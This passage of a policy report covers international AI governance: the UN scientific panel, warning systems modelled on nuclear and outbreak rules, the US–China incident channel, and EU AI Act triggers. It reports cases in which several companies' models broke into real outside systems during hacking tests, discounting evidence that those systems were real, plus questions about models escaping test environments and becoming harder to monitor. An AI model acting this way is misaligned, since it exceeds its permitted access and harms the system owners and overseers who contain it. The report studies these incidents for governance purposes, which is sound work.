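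The panel makes no policy recommendations, which its co-chairs think would politicise the evidence. It also cannot consider military uses of AI, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian matters. This is a serious restriction for hacking, since criminals, defenders and armed forces all use the same skill. The panel can describe what Mythos Preview does to a browser, for example, but cannot assess what a military would do with it.

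The two scientific reports agree on a great deal, including the evidence dilemma. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Bengio helps lead both and the UN panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report. The UN panel adds legitimacy, since almost every government that voted approved its membership.

Its findings went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A White House adviser spoke for the United States and emphasised adoption and economic growth.

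Four points of agreement emerged, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

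None of the four deals with how to recognise a dangerous capability or what to do about one. The consultations beforehand help to explain this, because governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking is reasonable for a country without reliable electricity or trained engineers, but it makes the Dialogue an unlikely place to settle thresholds for frontier models. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its mandate does not extend beyond that session.

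The summits that began at Bletchley have moved in a similar direction. Britain called the 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused it on the dangers of frontier models. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made safety commitments. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and placed business leaders alongside governments. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The agenda still covers the dangers of AI, but investment, access and development now take up some of the attention.

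### Keeping dangerous tests secret

Joint testing could spread dangerous knowledge. If ten institutes hold a set of questions about making pathogens, it can leak from any of them. A leak would also spoil the test, because a model trained on the answers would score well from memory.

UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure" as a remedy. Testers would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as hacking tasks, questions on chemical or biological weapons, and details of successful jailbreaks. Withholding this material reduces the danger but also prevents other governments from checking the score.

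The Network's exercises suggest a partial solution. Institutes can run the same harmless public tasks and compare their results. If the results match, each institute has better reason to trust what the others report from secret tasks. The third exercise relied mainly on public benchmarks, so it gave institutes this kind of practice but did not test how governments would handle secrets. This trust would not extend to China, which has not taken part.

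### Reports that arrive late

Scientific consensus also forms more slowly than models improve. The Safety Report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it did not cover that model. The UN panel did, but it reported a best FrontierMath score of 88%, which models had passed by September. The panel acknowledged that some of its other figures were minimum estimates, because models had improved since researchers published the results.

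Specific testing advice goes out of date just as quickly. In the third exercise, both models stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they had used a million. Less than a year later, newer models in AISI's tests were still improving as the budget rose to 50 million. A limit of one million tokens would be too low for these newer models, as the participants had warned it might be for more capable ones. Their general advice, to raise the budget until the score stops improving, still holds.

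This makes consensus reports a poor source of alerts. A minister who must decide within a week whether a new model is dangerous needs a test result. A report can explain beforehand what such a result would mean and how far to trust it, and this guidance changes less from month to month than the results do. The UN panel also plans shorter briefs between its annual reports, but the topics it has named so far, such as child safety and the environment, do not include dangerous capabilities.

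### Access that depends on a few companies

Most governments cannot test the newest models. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Companies built 91% of them. The United Nations panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models even if a company offers access.

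Institutes don't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models. Any institute can download one, run it without safeguards and study its internal workings, and another can repeat the test on the same file. This is a good reason for the Network to practise on them. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking, so testing them mostly shows how far a known capability has spread. The first sign of a new capability is more likely to appear in a closed model, where the developer decides who sees it.

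Allies of the United States have an additional worry, because their access to models can depend on Washington as well as on the company. An institute that loses access halfway through a test can't complete it. The American-led Pax Silica group, which cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by the end of June. After the US government's hold on Fable 5, many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to participants in a forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues.

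## Warning other governments

A test result helps another country only if that country's government learns of it in time to prepare. Most governments did not learn of Mythos Preview's hacking ability until Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and no international agreement required anyone to tell them sooner.

To build a warning system, governments must decide who has to report, what triggers a report, who receives it, how quickly and in how much detail, and what the recipient then does. They have already settled most of this for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, where the country that first learns of the danger also has reasons to keep quiet. The table compares the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) with the International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) last fully revised in 2005. In the table, IAEA stands for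 the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| | Nuclear accidents | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The state responsible for the facility | The state where the event occurs |
| Trigger | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and endanger another country | One case of any of four diseases, or an event that meets two of four criteria |
| Who receives it | Countries that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO |
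| Speed | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 to report it |
| Detail | Nature, time and place, followed by cause, size of release, weather and measurements | Laboratory results, source, cases, deaths and measures taken |
| What happens next | The IAEA passes the report on, and each country protects its own people | WHO can declare an emergency and recommend measures |

### Nuclear accidents and outbreaks

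A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station, had detected radiation that did not come from their plant. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later.

Each country names a contact point that must be available at all times. The convention does not tell recipients what to do, and has little need to, because civil-protection services already know to respond to fallout by testing milk, keeping people indoors and handing out iodine tablets. It sets no penalty for failing to report, but radiation is easy to measure, so a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to find out. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to.

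Health officials had a harder problem, because nobody can list every disease that might appear. Their rules combine a short list with a set of questions. A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza. For other worrying events, including illnesses that nobody can identify, officials ask:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
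- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must report.

WHO can also follow up reports from the press or other governments, and the country concerned then has 24 hours to reply. WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for details the next day and got them on 3 January.

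Prompt reporting can harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted flights from southern Africa.

### What carries over to a capability

Permanent contact points and a fixed list of details would work for AI with little change. The two-out-of-four test suits emergent capabilities particularly well, because it doesn't require anybody to have thought of the danger beforehand. An adapted version might ask:

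- Could the capability cause large-scale harm?
- Is it well beyond what forecasts and tests of earlier models had suggested?
- Could the capability, or harm from it, reach other countries within months?
- Would defenders abroad need to start work before the public hears of it?

Mythos Preview would have met at least two of these criteria, and arguably all four. If the health timetable had applied from 24 February, the first day of internal use, other governments would have been told by 27 February, 39 days before the announcement. This is the maximum extra warning they could have had, because Anthropic may not yet have understood the model's hacking ability in February.

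But nobody abroad can detect an AI capability the way Forsmark's workers detected fallout. Until somebody uses the model, only the developer and any testers it invites can know about it. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and recommends emergency channels between companies and their governments. A duty on governments to warn each other would achieve little unless companies have to tell their governments first. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, five times as long as the whole health timetable, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

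It is also less clear what the recipient should do. A ministry that learns a model can write browser exploits can tell its agencies to install updates faster, but there is no update for a flaw nobody has reported yet.

Rivals and criminals learn what to look for when they hear of an AI capability, whereas news of nuclear fallout doesn't create more fallout. It may also be impossible to tell afterwards whether a warning about a capability was right. If hospitals strengthen their defences and no attack comes, the warning may have prevented one, or it may have been a false alarm.

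### Warning by degrees

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, want warnings to begin well before a capability becomes dangerous. They break each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the lesser skills that lead up to it, and sort these into zones according to how close they are to a red line. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to share more detailed information with trusted bodies, without settling what or when. Pistillo and Stix would make the promise specific:

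1. The developer reports a precursory capability as soon as its own tests reveal it, before releasing the model.
2. The report goes to an AI security institute.
3. The institute guards the information more strictly the closer the capability is to the red line, and classifies it if necessary.
4. Institutes in different countries exchange these reports, using existing arrangements for classified material.

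For hacking, the zones might range from crashing a program, to taking control of it, to taking over a whole network. A report on Claude Opus 4.6's partial successes at hacking would have given other institutes a reason to prepare before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The scheme works best when people already know the steps that lead to a dangerous skill. Testers can divide hacking into stages because people have been breaking into computers for decades, but they can't list the precursors of a skill nobody has thought of. Even for a known skill, scores may stay flat at first while models improve, as Du and colleagues found with exam questions. The scheme also relies on cooperation between institutes, and China does not belong to their network.

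### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China has a separate arrangement with the United States. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced an agreement.

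The American and Chinese texts on AI are each three sentences long. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". In it, the two governments also agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is the seventh item in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). It has the same content but uses "AI" throughout instead of "SI" and places the exchange "in" November rather than "by" November.

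"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. Using this term instead of "AI" could matter if one government later argued that the agreement did not cover an accident with a less advanced system.

The two countries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that such working-level mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

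On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

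Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the incident channel. Trump said both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

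The most definite result was an agreement between the leaders, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could reduce the danger of an automated war, but it doesn't help either government warn the other about a model.

Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The governments also had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting provided none of these details, and as of early December there was no public sign that the channel was operating.

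A channel can be useful even if the threshold for using it is vague. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline for use simply "in time of emergency". But they specified the teleprinters, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier, so each side knew how a message would reach the other. The 2026 texts include neither a threshold nor practical arrangements.

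The word "incident" may exclude the most useful warnings. A capability that has not yet harmed anyone is not obviously an incident, so even if this agreement had existed in February, the United States could have kept quiet about Mythos Preview without violating it. If the two governments want early warning, the channel will have to cover newly discovered capabilities too.

### Models that broke into outside systems

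In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents of the kind the channel appears to be meant for. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Testers at the UK's AISI reported a separate case.

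CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar incidents involving Meta's and Google's models. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, also said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that handles statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

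According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also introduced monitoring designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the system automatically pauses the activity.

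A rule like the nuclear one would easily cover the Australian case. As soon as OpenAI reported the intrusion to the US government, Washington would tell Australia when it happened, which system was affected and what was known so far. Information about patient records could follow. Unauthorised entry into another country's systems, like a case of smallpox, belongs on the short list of events that governments report automatically.

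If a model had instead entered a Chinese ministry's network, the warning would have been more urgent. Chinese defenders would have seen an attack from an American company's computers and might have mistaken it for the work of American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche, whose *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article is cited by EconoTimes, thinks the lack of shared criteria leaves room for this kind of mistake.

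A message within an hour or so might prevent retaliation, but the 72 hours allowed for reporting an outbreak would be far too slow. OpenAI's 30-minute limit covers only the alert to its own staff. The company would still have to call its government, and an official would have to decide to use the channel and reach somebody in Beijing.

Beijing would also have to believe the message, since a spy agency could use the same excuse. The sender could support its account with records of what the model did and when the company stopped it. The American non-profit METR is reviewing the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a Chinese ministry might not accept an American reviewer. Technical experts from both countries would probably need to have worked together before the emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive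 technical information.

The companies in these cases are all American. If Chinese developers disclose less, most warnings will go from Washington to Beijing, and American officials may ask what they are getting in return. Warning Beijing about an accidental break-in still benefits the United States somewhat, because it reduces the risk of retaliation, but a warning about a new capability is harder to justify to a government that regards the recipient as its main rival.

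### The encryption weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery had caused no known harm, and the companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) describes no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) also covers the British and American government responses.

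| Who was told | When | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | First, before the announcement | A report from the companies |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | 2 December | Advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) to speed up the move to newer encryption |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | By 5 December | A briefing from the United States |
| The public | 5 December | News of the weaknesses, without the methods or the names of the algorithms |

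The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected algorithms now in use. It isn't publicly known which other governments received a briefing, or whether the United States told China.

The public warning was useful even without the details because a remedy already existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. An organisation can start switching to these standards without knowing what is wrong with its present encryption. A software patch is different because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Where possible, a warning should therefore tell recipients what to do without explaining how the attack works.

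A vague warning still has drawbacks. A bank with hundreds of systems can't tell which to replace first. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Naming the safe algorithms might have prevented some of the alarm, though it would also have narrowed the search for anyone looking for the weak ones.

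Secrecy may not last long, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third could do the same. Open-weight models have recently been about 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. If the same lag applied from the date of the announcement, outsiders could have the capability between early April and early July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, so even they might have little time. This estimate is very rough, because mathematical ability may spread at a different speed than hacking ability and the discoveries came from models that were not yet public.

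Switching encryption also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. A foreign ministry that starts six months late leaves another six months of traffic exposed to anyone who later learns how to read it. This is a good reason to warn other governments early, even if the first warning contains almost no detail.

The discovery would easily pass the two-out-of-four test, but some governments would have a reason to keep it secret. Unlike fallout from a neighbour's nuclear accident, a weakness in a neighbour's encryption can benefit an intelligence agency. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and the US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it for its own use. A government with that choice will be reluctant to accept a treaty that always requires disclosure.

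A duty with two levels might be more acceptable. Every government would receive the remedy and an estimate of the urgency, while trusted partners would also receive the evidence. The United States did something similar in December, but other countries had no right to the information at either level.

### False alarms

A government that receives too many false warnings will start to ignore them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that institutes test 100 new models a year and 2 of them have a certain dangerous capability. The test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is there, and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it isn't. If one institute's result is enough to trigger a warning, governments will receive an average of 1.8 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones a year. If two institutes must agree, and their errors are independent, those averages fall to about 1.6 and 0.2.

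| | One institute is enough | Two institutes must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings per year | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| False warnings per year | 4.9 | 0.25 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 27% | 87% |
| Share of dangerous models missed | 10% | 19% |

Requiring confirmation from another institute makes warnings far more reliable, but it delays them and nearly doubles the number of dangerous models missed. The gain in reliability would be smaller in practice, because institutes that use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes.

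Governments can avoid choosing between the columns by sending an unconfirmed warning first and upgrading it later. A precaution is worth taking if the probability that the warning is correct, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds the cost of the precaution. If installing security updates early cost $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so the first warning would be enough. Disconnecting a hospital's computers would do patients much more harm and should normally wait for confirmation.

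The American export order of June 2026 shows what can happen without graded warnings. Officials forced Fable 5 offline worldwide over a report that some of them reportedly later considered misleading. If they had first sent Anthropic and other governments' testers a notice marked "unconfirmed", with the evidence attached, the recipients could have repeated the experiment before anybody lost access.

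Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 governments has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). Dividing recipients into levels of access reduces this risk, but countries with less access may suspect, sometimes correctly, that they are missing information they need.

### Building the rest of the system

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments prepare jointly for severe incidents that cross borders. They would agree on compatible categories of incident and a common set of details to report, name national contact points, set up secure channels based on existing arrangements, and hold joint exercises. Apart from the exercises, these measures closely resemble those in the nuclear convention, and they would fill most of the gaps in the US–China agreement.

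For reporting within each country, Microsoft distinguishes mandatory reports of defined critical incidents from "protected sharing" of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signals. Such protection usually means that officials can't simply use a report to punish whoever sent it. American pilots, for instance, can report near misses to NASA in confidence. Protecting AI companies in this way would encourage them to report a worrying capability before it did damage, but it could also shield a careless company from the consequences. Microsoft builds and sells AI, so it has an interest in how much protection governments give. A reasonable compromise would avoid punishing companies for reporting early but still hold them responsible for negligence that caused the problem.

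Chatham House would go further and give the international network of AI security institutes a formal role in crises, including teams of technical experts who could respond across borders. The institutes already have agreements with some developers and have run tests together, so they could help a foreign ministry work out what a warning means. But a team from allied countries would have trouble getting access to an incident in China. Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements in advance, because governments have little time to negotiate once a crisis begins. As a precedent, it cites the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases and was drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016.

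Exercises would be the easiest place to start. The IAEA regularly holds them for nuclear accidents, and the simplest ones check whether national contact points receive and answer a message. The United States and China could run the same check on their AI channel without first agreeing on what counts as a serious incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

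## Setting limits on capabilities that do not yet exist

Governments can act quickly on a warning only if they have already agreed how to respond. They have to agree before anyone knows which capability will appear, because writing a law takes years, while developing a new model takes months. Negotiators settled the main terms of the European Union's AI Act in December 2023, more than two years before AISI first saw a model take over a simulated company network.

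Since the drafters can't name the capability, they have to choose a trigger, which is something measurable that makes precautions compulsory.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it measures | When it takes effect | What it misses | Where it overreaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculation used in training | Before training starts | Small models with good data or targeted practice | Large models with no dangerous skill |
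| Tested capability | Score on a chosen test | When somebody runs the test | Skills without a test, and skills that weak elicitation fails to bring out | Tests that are easier than the real task |
| Departure from trend | Gap between a score and its forecast | When somebody runs the test, even if the score is still low | Dangers that grow at the expected pace | Harmless surprises and lucky scores |
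| Incident | Harm or a near miss | Afterwards | Harm that nobody notices or traces to a model | Accidents caused mainly by human error |

A compute threshold can take effect before the model exists, because developers have to reserve chips in advance. *Recital 112*, a part of the AI Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as a reason for requiring early notice. But compute is only loosely related to skill, and the relation changes. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given skill every year, one that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 will miss it.

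A capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger, but it works only if evaluators think of the right test and give the model enough tokens to show what it can do.

A trend trigger applies when a model scores well above the forecast, so no one has to decide how much capability is dangerous. For example, regulators might require further testing whenever a score is more than two standard errors above the forecast. On one benchmark, an ordinary model would exceed that limit by chance about 2.3% of the time. With 50 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 68%. Raising the limit to three standard errors cuts this to about 7%, but smaller jumps in capability would then go undetected. The trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking, with an interval of 3 to 13 months, so it would have been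 unclear whether the model had exceeded a six-month limit.

An incident trigger can work even if nobody foresaw the capability, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Counting near misses as incidents reduces that problem.

### One model, four results

Suppose a company trains a programming model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model turns out to be good at taking over the controllers that run pumps and valves in waterworks, although nobody intended it to be. The company's hacking tests cover only office networks. The expected score on those tests, based on earlier models, was 8%, with a standard error of 3 points, but the new model scores 18%.

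| Trigger | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Not reached |
| Tested capability | 25% on the office-network test | Not reached |
| Departure from trend | Three standard errors above forecast | Reached before release (3.3 standard errors) |
| Incident | Serious disruption of infrastructure | Reached four months after release, when a waterworks shuts down |

Small changes to the rules would alter the first two results. If the company also spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP generating artificial training data and the rule counts that compute, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the compute trigger takes effect before training. If an institute repeats the hacking test with ten times the token budget and the model scores 30%, the model crosses the capability threshold too.

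The trend trigger works best here, but only because the company was already testing a related skill. The surprising score shows that the model is unusually good at hacking, but somebody still has to think of trying it on a waterworks. Without any hacking tests, only the incident trigger would have worked.

No single trigger is good enough, so a sensible law would use several for different purposes. Compute is easy to measure and known early, so it is suitable for deciding whose models to examine, but it is too poor a guide to what those models can do to be a good basis for restricting them.

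### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The AI Act combines three of the four triggers in binding law. It applies to general-purpose AI models and adds stricter duties for those "with systemic risk".

Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to such capabilities that can spread widely through the products and services built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the model's reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

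Neither definition mentions a particular skill, so both can cover a capability that nobody had thought of in 2023. But the standard for high-impact capabilities is relative and rises with every new leading model. A model that can break into company networks meets it while the model is among the best, but may no longer meet it two years later, even though its attacks would do as much harm. The word "foreseeable" creates another gap. On a literal reading, harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen counts only once it occurs, unless the model's reach brings it within the definition.

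Regulators can't easily apply such a definition to a model still in training, so the Act uses compute as a stand-in. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times as much as GPT-3. *Recital 111* counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial data toward the total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is nevertheless not among the most capable, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

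The threshold already covers more models than its drafters had in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a July 2025 statement by the Commission-appointed independent experts who drafted detailed guidance for developers. The experts had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the stricter duties, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold or basing it partly on capability. The Commission can do both, but the figure was still 10^25 after the Act's last amendment, in July 2026.

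The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with the number of weights, the training data and the compute. Recital 111 also mentions autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act could reach the imagined waterworks model this way, provided that the Commission learned of its hacking scores.

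Improvements after release are harder to catch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The tool-use fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied used about 0.1% of the original training compute, so a company could improve a model greatly and still stay far below the limit.

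### What developers have to do

The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the four duties in Article 55. Developers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
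- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

These duties are broad, so most large developers rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its part on safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety part. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

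The Code requires companies to assess four dangers in every case, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the precautions each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

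Several other provisions deal with unexpected results. Companies run quick tests at set points in training, such as after a certain amount of time or compute. They also have to do open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". When they compare a result with a tier, they add a safety margin because the test may not have drawn out everything the model can do and the model may improve afterwards. This margin is much like the buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

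According to the law firm BCLP, companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Code's main weakness is that each company defines its own tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. Two companies could set very different limits for hacking and both follow the Code, as long as they justify their choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop its own means of checking claims about compute and test results. Checking such claims is even harder between rival governments.

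### Reaching developers outside Europe

According to the European Commission's guidance, the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A model counts as on the market if people in the EU can use it online, download it or find it inside an app, so the Act covers both American online services and Chinese models offered for download. Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties unless the model has systemic risk.

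Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. A large developer is unlikely to maintain a separate, weaker safety process for the rest of the world, so customers outside the EU may also benefit.

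A developer that gives its weights away and sells little in Europe has much less to fear. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but copies already downloaded would keep working. A company can also avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. Europeans would then be unable to use the model, but people abroad could still use it to attack them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

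The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access, order changes and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

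On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Claude models had entered outside systems during tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that companies got their models under control. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he also pointed out that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

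Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies tested models in environments the models couldn't break out of. By November the Commission was also asking about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

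*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The case may depend on whether the Act's research exemption covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research or development before putting them on the market, and several lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Act. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from "development", and the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to do so. Its argument would be stronger if versions of the models involved were already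 on sale in the EU, though in September it declined to say which were.

If the lawyers are right, the exemption is a serious gap for emergent capabilities, because the Act would apply least when developers first discover a new capability, often during internal tests.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had asked for 100.

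### What companies promised at Seoul

Companies had made similar promises voluntarily at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised that before the Paris summit of February 2025 it would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 27 governments and the EU also said they would work on shared thresholds, but the statement from the Paris summit contained none.

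By March 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers and gives dated frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for the other three, all Chinese, although one of them, Z.ai, was an original signatory.

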